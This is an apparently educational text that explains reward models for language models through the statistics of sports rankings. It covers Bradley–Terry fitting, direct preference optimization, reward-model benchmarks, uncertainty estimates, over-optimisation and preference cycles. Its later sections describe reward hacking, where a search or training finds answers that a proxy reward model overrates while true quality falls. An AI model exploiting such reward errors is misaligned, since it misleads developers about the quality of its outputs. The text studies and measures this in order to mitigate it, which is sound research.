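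where $x_i$ is a list of features, $v$ is a list of weights shared by all items, and $a_i$ is the item's own adjustment. Suppose that each doubling of a squad's value adds 0.5 to a club's score. A new club whose squad is worth a quarter as much as the champion's then starts one unit below the champion, with a 27% chance of beating it.

The features can also describe the conditions of a contest, such as the surface of a tennis court. In horse racing there may be more features than races. For such data, *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate adjustment for each horse but assumes that most features have no effect. A penalty sets many of the shared weights to exactly zero. The paper tests the method on races in Hong Kong.

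A reward model replaces the weighted sum $v^\top x_i$ with a neural network that takes the prompt and the answer as input. It also sets every individual adjustment $a_i$ to zero, because a single comparison is too little data to estimate one. Fang and colleagues explain that the disconnected graph is then not a problem, since all the pairs help estimate the same function.

Without the adjustments, the network can underrate some answers. A club that keeps doing better than its squad value suggests will get a higher $a_i$, but no such adjustment raises the score of an answer that judges like for a reason the network has not learned to detect. The network will also underrate other answers with the same merit until developers collect enough comparisons that reveal it.

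A large network can have far more weights than there are comparisons, so it may learn to put every training pair in the right order. Scaling up all its scores would then always lower the loss, so the best fit would be infinite, as it is for an unbeaten team. Anthropic limited such overfitting by usually going through the data only once. That is common advice, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that more than one pass can help.

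A reward model's scores need to carry over to new answers. In Anthropic's experiments, accuracy on unseen pairs rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data helped by about the same amount. Larger networks also did better. But the reward models failed badly on a few pairs that people had written. In one pair, which answered a question about US presidential elections, they strongly favoured a detailed answer with mistakes over a better one that admitted to not knowing. Anthropic suggested that the reward models failed because they had trained only on answers written by AI models.

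### A constant for every prompt

HH-RLHF, like most preference data, compares only answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one prompt leaves their differences unchanged, so the data cannot determine that constant. The ratings in a league have one such constant, whereas a reward model has one for every prompt.

This is harmless if developers only use the scores to choose between answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is also harmless in the usual form of reinforcement learning. All the answers to a prompt gain the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't affect which answers the language model learns to write.

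The constant does matter if someone compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping only answers that score above 2 as training data for another model. Poor answers to a prompt with a high constant would then be kept. Since the network uses the same weights for every prompt, it will probably give similar prompts similar constants, but nobody can check those constants against the judges' choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the same problem arises between whole subjects, such as poetry and code, if judges never compare answers across them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds labels that mark some answers as good, normal or bad, to tie the scores to an absolute scale.

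### Does the method find the true rewards?

Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a reward model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. For most pairs of answers, the differences between scores also approach the true differences in reward. The theorem represents a prompt and its answer together as an embedding, a fixed list of $d$ numbers. It assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of these numbers, that judges choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that few comparisons are extremely one-sided. The network must also be of a suitable size, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss.

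The theorem gives reward models a justification that the classical theory of leagues could not provide, because it lets the number of answers grow as fast as the number of comparisons. But it says little about how much data one needs in practice. With one plausible choice of the smoothness conditions, the error bound for $n$ comparisons shrinks roughly like

$$n^{-4/(4 + d)}.$$

Halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons if the embedding has 10 numbers, and more than $10^{75}$ times as many if it has 1,000, which is still small for a language model. Reward models work with far less data, presumably because people's preferences depend on relatively few of the patterns in an embedding.

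The proof also shows that score differences can be estimated most precisely when the two answers are close in quality, as with even matches in sport. If the win probability is off by one percentage point, the score difference is off by 0.04 when the answers are equally good, but by about 1 when the better answer wins 99% of the time.

### Does only the order matter?

Someone betting on a match needs a probability, but a developer often needs only the best of several answers. In best-of-N sampling, a common method, the language model writes $N$ answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Doubling all the scores, or changing them in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't change which answer is kept. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model for this purpose only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency.

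If so, developers can use a simpler method than the Bradley–Terry model. They label every preferred answer "good" and every rejected answer "bad", ignore which answers were paired, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the answer. The classifier's log-odds of "good" then serve as the score.

The classifier estimates an answer's chance of winning without considering its opponent, much like ranking teams by their share of wins. In sport, such a ranking is unfair to teams with hard schedules. This is probably less of a problem for preference data, because both answers to a prompt often come from the same language model and so tend to be of similar quality.

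Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used three open language models, each with and without extra training on examples, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The annotators were simulated. An existing reward model, which they called the golden one, supplied the "true" rewards, and the chance that a simulated annotator picked the better answer was

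$$\sigma(c\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in true reward and $c$ sets the annotator's skill. They varied $c$ so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong, and used between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. For each setting they trained a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier with a similar network, and a classifier made of decision trees. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 answers to new prompts, and the golden reward model scored its picks.

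The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The more cautious plain-language account describes the classifiers as comparable to Bradley–Terry in most experiments. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with every score multiplied by $c$, so a wrong formula can't explain the method's weaker results. The classifiers' advantage must come from how the methods handle limited and noisy data.

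These results apply most directly to small reward models that work from fixed embeddings. Commercial developers often train the whole network, and real annotators make less regular errors. The best-of-500 test also measures only how well a model orders responses, so it couldn't reveal any harm from badly scaled scores.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

The formula also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. A judge could decide, for example, whether a poem is a better response to its prompt than a piece of tax advice is to another. Sun, Shen and Ton compare current practice to ranking young footballers who play only within their own city. They propose comparing answers across prompts, like holding matches between cities. Such comparisons would connect the graph and determine the constant for each prompt.

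Comparing answers to different prompts could also make the labels more reliable. Suppose the rewards of answers to one prompt follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and annotators have a skill of $c = 1$. They will then label about 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average reward also varies between prompts, with a variance of 3, the rewards of two answers to different prompts typically differ by twice as much, and annotators label about 78% of those pairs correctly.

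In the experiments, reward models trained on pairs from different prompts did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was greatest when answers to the same prompt were nearly equal in quality. To test this, Sun and colleagues ranked ten answers to each prompt and trained on the middle two. Same-prompt training then often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt training still worked. When they trained on the best and worst instead, cross-prompt training had little advantage. Pairs drawn at random were about as similar as the middle two, so the problem may be common in practice.

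However, the golden reward model can compare a poem with tax advice because it gives each of them a number. If its developers trained it only on same-prompt choices, those comparisons depend partly on constants that no judge checked. People may also find it confusing to compare responses to different prompts, for example when one prompt is much harder than the other. The experiments therefore show that cross-prompt labels would be valuable if people could give them reliably, but whether they can still needs testing with human annotators.

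### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the language model itself. Its derivation starts from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the chance that the language model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same chance before this training. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

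$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

The chances $\pi(y \mid x)$ must add up to 1. Maximising under that constraint, by setting the derivative for each answer equal to the same constant, gives

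$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the chances add up to 1. Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. It is therefore one of the constants that cancel when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this expression into the reward-model loss leaves

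$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the same likelihood as before, with the reward written in terms of the language model's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward model can be written this way after adding a suitable constant for each prompt, so the substitution loses no generality.

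Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14, which predicts that judges choose the preferred answer 53.5% of the time. For the prediction to reach 75%, the ratio between the two probabilities must grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049. If both answers are 200 tokens long, training can achieve this by raising the probability of each token in the preferred answer, and lowering that of each token in the rejected one, by less than 3%.

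The size of each training step is again proportional to $1 - p$. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the model's implied rewards had the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the language model degenerate. With the weighting, the method matched or beat standard reinforcement learning at summarising text and holding a dialogue, in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

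The problem with unbeaten teams also arises here. If judges always prefer one answer to another, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, however strong the penalty was meant to be. Sun and colleagues cite this objection from Azar and others (2023). A separate reward model can also get infinite scores, but its developers can stop fitting it early and still apply the full penalty when they train the language model.

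The formula for the best policy shows that the size of reward differences matters in reinforcement learning, whereas only their order matters in best-of-N sampling. If the original model gives two answers equally often, $\beta$ is 1 and their rewards differ by 1, the trained model gives the better answer in 73% of the cases where it gives either one. If the rewards differ by 3, that rises to 95%.

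Researchers disagree about which method works better. Sun and colleagues cite evidence in favour of training a separate reward model, while Malik and colleagues mention reports that direct methods often do better. A language model trained with a direct method can also score answers, using its implied reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why these scores tend to rank unseen answers less well than those of a separate reward model.

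### Testing on unseen pairs

The basic test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher, with equal scores counted as half. Guessing gives 50%. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the accuracy, and neither does multiplying all scores by a positive number.

A perfect score may be impossible if the "right" answers come from people's votes. If judges favour the better answer of each pair only 70% of the time, even a reward model that scored every answer correctly would match their votes only 70% of the time. Benchmark designers have therefore also built pairs in which one answer is demonstrably wrong. PPE, for example, has one part with 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena votes and another with pairs that have a known correct answer (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025).

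The choice of test can reverse a ranking. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results for more than 20 reward models and AI judges. They scored between 81.5% and 93.8% on RewardBench, the earliest test of this kind, and between 56.6% and 68.3% on the Arena votes. The model that scored highest on RewardBench scored lowest on the Arena votes. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, predicted the votes best. The paper leaves RewardBench out of its preferred average because some models may have trained on its questions.

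Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, a reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on it. Part of that drop comes from the format, because a model that is right on 90% of pairs would get only 73% of these questions right if its three comparisons were independent.

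These were some of the results in 2025, in percent:

| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Facts | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
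| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The Skywork model, which had the highest average, is an 8-billion-parameter reward model that gives each answer a single score. The other three are language models acting as judges. The ties category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests the order of the scores, since every right answer must score above every wrong one, and also their sizes, since the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones.

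A year later, single-score models were still close to the top. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a language model detailed instructions for evaluating answers, and its best version scored 85.0% on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1% for the same Skywork model. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of about one point from sampling alone, so the lead isn't clear. *Skill-RM* led on JudgeBench, 82.1% to 80.0%, but trailed on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads the reward model, 91.5% to 92.8%.

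*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences stated in the prompt. It also rewords the prompts, because a model may pick the best answer and still rank the others inconsistently when the wording changes.

A reward model's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will produce a good language model. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling but predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Reinforcement learning could give much worse results when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. A developer who picks the top reward model on the leaderboard may therefore do worse than one who picks a lower-ranked reward model from the same family as the model being trained.

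### Rewards checked by programs

Some tasks need no reward model. A program can check a maths answer against the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. Reinforcement learning can use the result directly, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong. These rewards have no undetermined constants, because the program marks each answer against a fixed standard instead of against another answer. This is like timing runners instead of only recording who won each race.

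Programs also do well at some of the tasks on which reward models score lowest. All four models in the table did worst at following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", and the best result was 66.3%. Malik and colleagues used simple programs to check which answers had followed those instructions.

No program can check whether an explanation is clear, a story is moving or a piece of advice is tactful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Diffusion Reward Models* that training for such general purposes still depends on learned reward models. The two dominant designs they name are single-score models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and language models that write out a judgement. Their own design predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one, but they still include the Bradley–Terry loss when they train it on preference data.

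## Can a reward model know when it is unsure?

The standard error of a player's rating depends mainly on how many games the player has played. A similar count doesn't help with a reward model, because most of the answers it scores have never been in a comparison. An ordinary reward model also gives one number per answer, whether its training data contained thousands of similar answers or none. Any estimate of its uncertainty has to start from the model's weights, which all the answers share.

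### The standard error of a reward

The mathematics is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r(x, y) = \theta^\top \phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ lists the features of an answer and $\theta$ lists their weights. For two answers, let $z$ be the first answer's features minus the second's. The difference in their rewards is then $\theta^\top z$, and the first answer wins with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$.

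A game between two players provides information $p(1-p)$ about the difference between their scores. A comparison between two answers provides the same amount about $\theta^\top z$, and nothing about changes in the weights that leave $\theta^\top z$ the same. Adding this up over all the comparisons gives the information matrix

$$H = \sum_k p_k(1 - p_k)\, z_k z_k^\top + \lambda I.$$

The last term comes from a prior in which each weight follows a bell curve with variance $1/\lambda$. The inverse of $H$ approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the weights. If the features of two new answers differ by $d$, then

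$$\text{variance of the reward difference} \approx d^\top H^{-1} d.$$

This has the same form as the effective resistance between two players. If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, the sum becomes the matrix of the comparison graph. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) point out the connection in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, using a version of the matrix without the factors $p(1-p)$.

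Suppose an answer's only features are its numbers of worked examples and of errors. Judges have made 400 comparisons between answers that differ by one worked example and four between answers that differ by one error, all fairly even. Each comparison provides information of about 0.25, so without a prior, $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standard errors are then:

| Difference between two new answers | Standard error of the reward difference |
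|---|---|
| One worked example | 0.1 |
| Five worked examples | 0.5 |
| One error | 1.0 |
| Five errors | 5.0 |

The estimated difference in reward between two answers can therefore be quite precise even if no judge has seen either answer, which is impossible for two players who have never played anyone. The uncertainty grows as answers become more extreme. If the answers in the training data never differed in some feature, only the prior limits the uncertainty about that feature's weight, much as only the prior limits the uncertainty about the relative strength of two leagues that never play each other.

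But the formula covers only errors in the weights. If judges also care about tone and no feature measures it, the formula adds no uncertainty for tone.

### Ranking by the lower bound

Zhu and colleagues use these standard errors to choose answers more cautiously. For a single prompt, their pessimistic estimate is

$$\hat\theta^\top d - c\,\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d},$$

where $d$ is now the difference between an answer's features and those of a reference answer, and $c$ sets the level of caution. The reference is needed because comparisons within a prompt say nothing about the constant for that prompt. The leaderboards that show a TrueSkill mean minus three standard deviations follow the same idea.

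For example, suppose answer A has beaten B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, while C has met B once and won. Set B's reward to 0, and use a prior with a standard deviation of 2 for the other two:

| Answer | Estimated reward | Standard error | Estimate minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| C | 1.04 | 1.50 | −1.96 |

The plain estimate ranks C first because of a single vote, while the lower bound ranks A first. If C's true reward is −1, it had a 27% chance of winning that vote, and more comparisons between A and B would not reduce this risk.

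A short argument shows why this works in general. Suppose every true reward is within $w(y)$ of its estimate. Let $\hat y$ be the answer with the highest lower bound and $y^*$ the answer that is really best. Then

$$r(\hat y) \ge \text{lower}(\hat y) \ge \text{lower}(y^*) \ge r(y^*) - 2w(y^*).$$

The loss from the pessimistic choice is at most twice the uncertainty about the best answer, however uncertain the others are. Zhu and colleagues prove that a choice based on the plain estimate has no such protection. With just four possible answers, its average loss can be at least 0.1 no matter how large the number of comparisons $n$ is, while the loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

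The guarantee is useful only if the data cover the best answer well. If the best answer is unlike anything in the data, a pessimistic method will probably rank a more conventional answer above it.

### From fixed features to networks

A large network has so many weights that the full matrix $H$ is too big to invert. One workaround, the Bayesian last layer, freezes most of the network and uses the outputs of its last hidden layer as the fixed features, so the formulas above apply directly. Stanford's course material uses a similar approximation for curved reward functions, and its intervals also widen where data are sparse.

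An ensemble is a set of reward models trained with different random starting points or different samples of the data. The standard deviation of their scores for an answer serves as the measure of uncertainty. To save computing time, developers often share one network across the ensemble and train only a small final part for each member. They have to keep the members' scores on a common level, since two members could rank every answer identically and still differ by 10 points on each one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of four methods, does this with a penalty that keeps the rewards in each pair centred near zero.

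A third type of reward model outputs a probability for each possible rating of an answer. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, these ratings form a short ordered scale, and the chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. The distribution can have two peaks if some judges love an answer and others hate it.

That kind of spread is different from the uncertainty in $H$. When judges split evenly over two answers, a reward model with plenty of data will correctly predict 50%. A model with no relevant data may also predict 50%. More comparisons would reduce the uncertainty only in the second case, and a wide distribution of ratings doesn't show which case applies. The distribution is also an output of the network, so it can be wrong about unfamiliar answers, just as a single score can.

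### Are the uncertainties right?

*RewardUQ* trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. For the two model sizes it examined in detail, every method's predicted probabilities differed from the share of predictions that came true by less than 10 percentage points on average. The truth fell outside the upper and lower bounds on the probabilities by less than one point on average.

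The result for the bounds is weaker than it sounds, because this measure penalises only bounds that are too narrow. A reward model that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would score perfectly. *RewardUQ* therefore also used a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. Bayesian last layers did best in most settings, but an ensemble did better on one of the training sets. The starting network often mattered more than the method, and starting from one already trained as a reward model helped.

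*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) similarly found that existing methods, including ensembles, helped to identify reliable predictions, but their usefulness varied across three preference datasets. The paper's own method adds intervals calibrated on separate data. In one comparison, this lowered the average error on the most confident half of the predictions from 0.052 to 0.016.

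A reward model can also become overconfident if developers record only the majority's choice, because a pair that splits judges 51 to 49 then looks the same in the data as one that splits them 99 to 1. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recommend training on the vote proportions where they are available.

Calibration is easier to check for process reward models, which estimate whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, because a researcher can let a language model finish the solution many times and count its successes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that these reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when weaker language models were finishing the solutions. Standard recalibration methods did poorly on unfamiliar problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, although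 the paper's own method did better.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) combined an ensemble with a second network, trained on held-out data, that turns the ensemble's scores into a probability. This method's average Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.167 for another method, QR-PRM. Rescaling a single reward model's outputs using the same held-out data usually did worse than either. Calibration can therefore improve a good deal, but probabilities that are accurate on familiar problems may not be accurate on unfamiliar ones.

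### A search finds the errors

A developer who uses a reward model to choose or train on answers is in effect searching for answers that the model overrates, because an answer can get a high estimated reward by being good or by being overrated. Chess ratings don't face this problem in the same way, since a federation rates the players who turn up and nobody searches through millions of possible players for one that the system overrates.

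Suppose ten answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest-scoring answer will look better than it is by 1.54 × 0.5, or about 0.77. The same bias arises when a company publishes the best of several leaderboard results. Here the bias doesn't lead to a worse choice, because all ten answers are equally good.

If the answers do differ in quality, searching helps. Suppose quality and error both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Then 80% of the winner's apparent advantage is real, by the formula used earlier for leaderboard variants. With noise of this kind, searching through more answers always increases the expected quality, but by less than it appears to.

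Rare large errors can. Keep the same bell curves, but suppose one answer in 1,000 has some odd feature, such as a list of invented references. These odd answers have a true reward of −2, but the reward model gives them 6:

| Answers searched | Chance that at least one is odd | Winner's average estimated reward | Winner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.76 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.11 | 1.84 |
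| 1,000 | 63% | 5.13 | −0.20 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 6.00 | −2.00 |

The estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward rises and then falls, a pattern called over-optimisation. An accuracy test on random pairs would barely detect this, because only about one pair in 500 would include an odd answer.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known early measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% were reserved for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised answers for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

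To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which is the average over the new model's answers of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the quantity in the usual training penalty. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With $d$ for its square root, the gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

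The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Independent bell-curve noise could not be the whole explanation, because the gold scores fell.

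Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit methods such as direct preference optimization, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and searched through up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that a search could reach rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while $\log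 M$ did almost as well at 99.0% and a straight line in $M$ explained only 57%.

Either way, the returns diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would increase it by only 40%. The theory behind the curve treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve, and proves that the expected gain is at most

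$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2qM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence, and $q$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ reaches the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. For best-of-$N$ sampling, $K$ is about $\log N - 1$, so with ten times as many comparisons, it is worth searching through roughly ten times as many answers.

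Over-optimisation also occurs in smaller searches and with other kinds of reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used each of three reward models to pick the best of up to 405 answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its picks the highest scores of the three, but the gold model scored them lowest. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models with rewards based on checklists and tested them on unfamiliar medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

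### Combining several reward models

An ensemble allows developers to be pessimistic about answers on which its members disagree. They can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\big(\text{average of } e^{-r_i/\beta}\big),$$

where $r_i$ is the score from member $i$. With a large $\beta$ this is close to the average, and with a small $\beta$ it is close to the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$.

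Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2, while all ten score a rival answer 1. The disputed answer wins on average score, 1.2 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives it −0.46, so the rival wins. The bell-curve version can be badly wrong here, since with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives the disputed answer −13, although no model scored it below −2. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly, and Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71% for five members.

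A bigger problem is that reward models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right),$$

as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out. For the ten equally good answers, each reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging several such models changes the winner's apparent advantage as follows:

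| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of the average's error | Winner's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, using more than ten models brings almost no further benefit. Pessimism can't remove the shared errors either, because they don't make the models' scores differ. If every model overrates a confident tone by 1 point, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were 1 point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish these two cases from the scores alone.

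According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and others found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, but their members still shared some errors. Ensembles helped more when their members differed before training on preferences. Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

Finding errors shared by a whole ensemble requires an outside check, such as a program that tests the answer or a separate judge. But the check's random errors look like shared errors of the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest using two checks whose errors are independent of each other.

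### Knowing when to stop

The other approach is to optimise less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends limiting how far the language model moves from its starting point and stopping before quality falls, but adds that this can't fix an unreliable reward model. The usual KL penalty is one such limit, and Zhu and colleagues see it as a rough substitute for pessimism in large networks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, the penalty only had the effect of stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

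Developers can't find the right stopping point from the proxy score, since it keeps rising. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small number of gold-scored answers to set how strongly to optimise the proxy. Developers could also ask human judges to compare answers from the current language model with those from an earlier version. About 600 independent comparisons are just enough to distinguish a 54% win rate from 50%. Developers have to repeat the check as training continues, because the language model keeps writing new kinds of answers.

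## What if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A?

In rock, paper, scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. No set of scores for the three options can agree with all the results. Something similar can happen in sport if a player's style works well against some opponents and badly against others. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a cycle, because it gives each contestant a single score.

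### Real cycles and lucky ones

Three contestants form a cycle if A is more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. A few results that form a cycle are only weak evidence that the underlying probabilities do, because luck can produce the same results. If three equal teams play one another once, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle occurs a quarter of the time. Cycles also occur by luck when the teams are unequal. With the win probabilities of 68%, 68% and 82% fitted to the three-team league, one round of three games ends in a cycle 17% of the time.

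The direction of the cycles is more informative. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, a cycle and its reverse are equally probable, at 8.4% each in this league, whereas a real cycle would keep appearing in the same direction. Establishing a real cycle takes a lot of data. If each team has a 55% chance of beating the next, each pair must play about 270 games before its stronger team's advantage has even a 50% chance of being statistically clear.

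### Splitting a table of log-odds

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds $\ell_{AB}$ that A beats B is A's score minus B's, so $\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$, and the same holds for longer loops. In general, log-odds don't add up to zero around a loop, but the Hodge decomposition splits any complete table of them in exactly one way into score differences and a cyclic part that adds up to zero for each contestant. A contestant's score is its average log-odds against everyone, counting 0 against itself, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the score differences.

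For three contestants, the cyclic part is a single number $c$:

$$\ell_{AB} = u_A - u_B + c, \quad \ell_{BC} = u_B - u_C + c, \quad \ell_{CA} = u_C - u_A + c,$$

so $c$ is a third of the sum around the loop.

In the three-team league, A won 75% of its games against B and against C, and B won 75% against C. Suppose these are the true chances. Then $\ell_{AB}$ and $\ell_{BC}$ are 1.10 and $\ell_{CA}$ is −1.10, which gives A, B and C scores of 0.73, 0 and −0.73. The cyclic part is 0.37, even though A is clearly the best team and C the worst.

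Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work out how large the cyclic part must be before the order itself breaks down. Suppose A's score is 1 above B's, and B's is 1 above C's:

| Cyclic part $c$ | A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 27% |

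Strong stochastic transitivity fails once $c$ is above 0.5, but C becomes the favourite against A only when $c$ is above 2. A cyclic part can therefore make the forecasts worse even when it is far too small to create a cycle.

A cyclic part can also arise without clashing styles. If the Thurstone–Mosteller model were true, and A had a 75% chance of beating B and B a 75% chance of beating C, then A would have a 91.1% chance of beating C. The log-odds would have a cyclic part of −0.04 only because the logistic curve is the wrong one.

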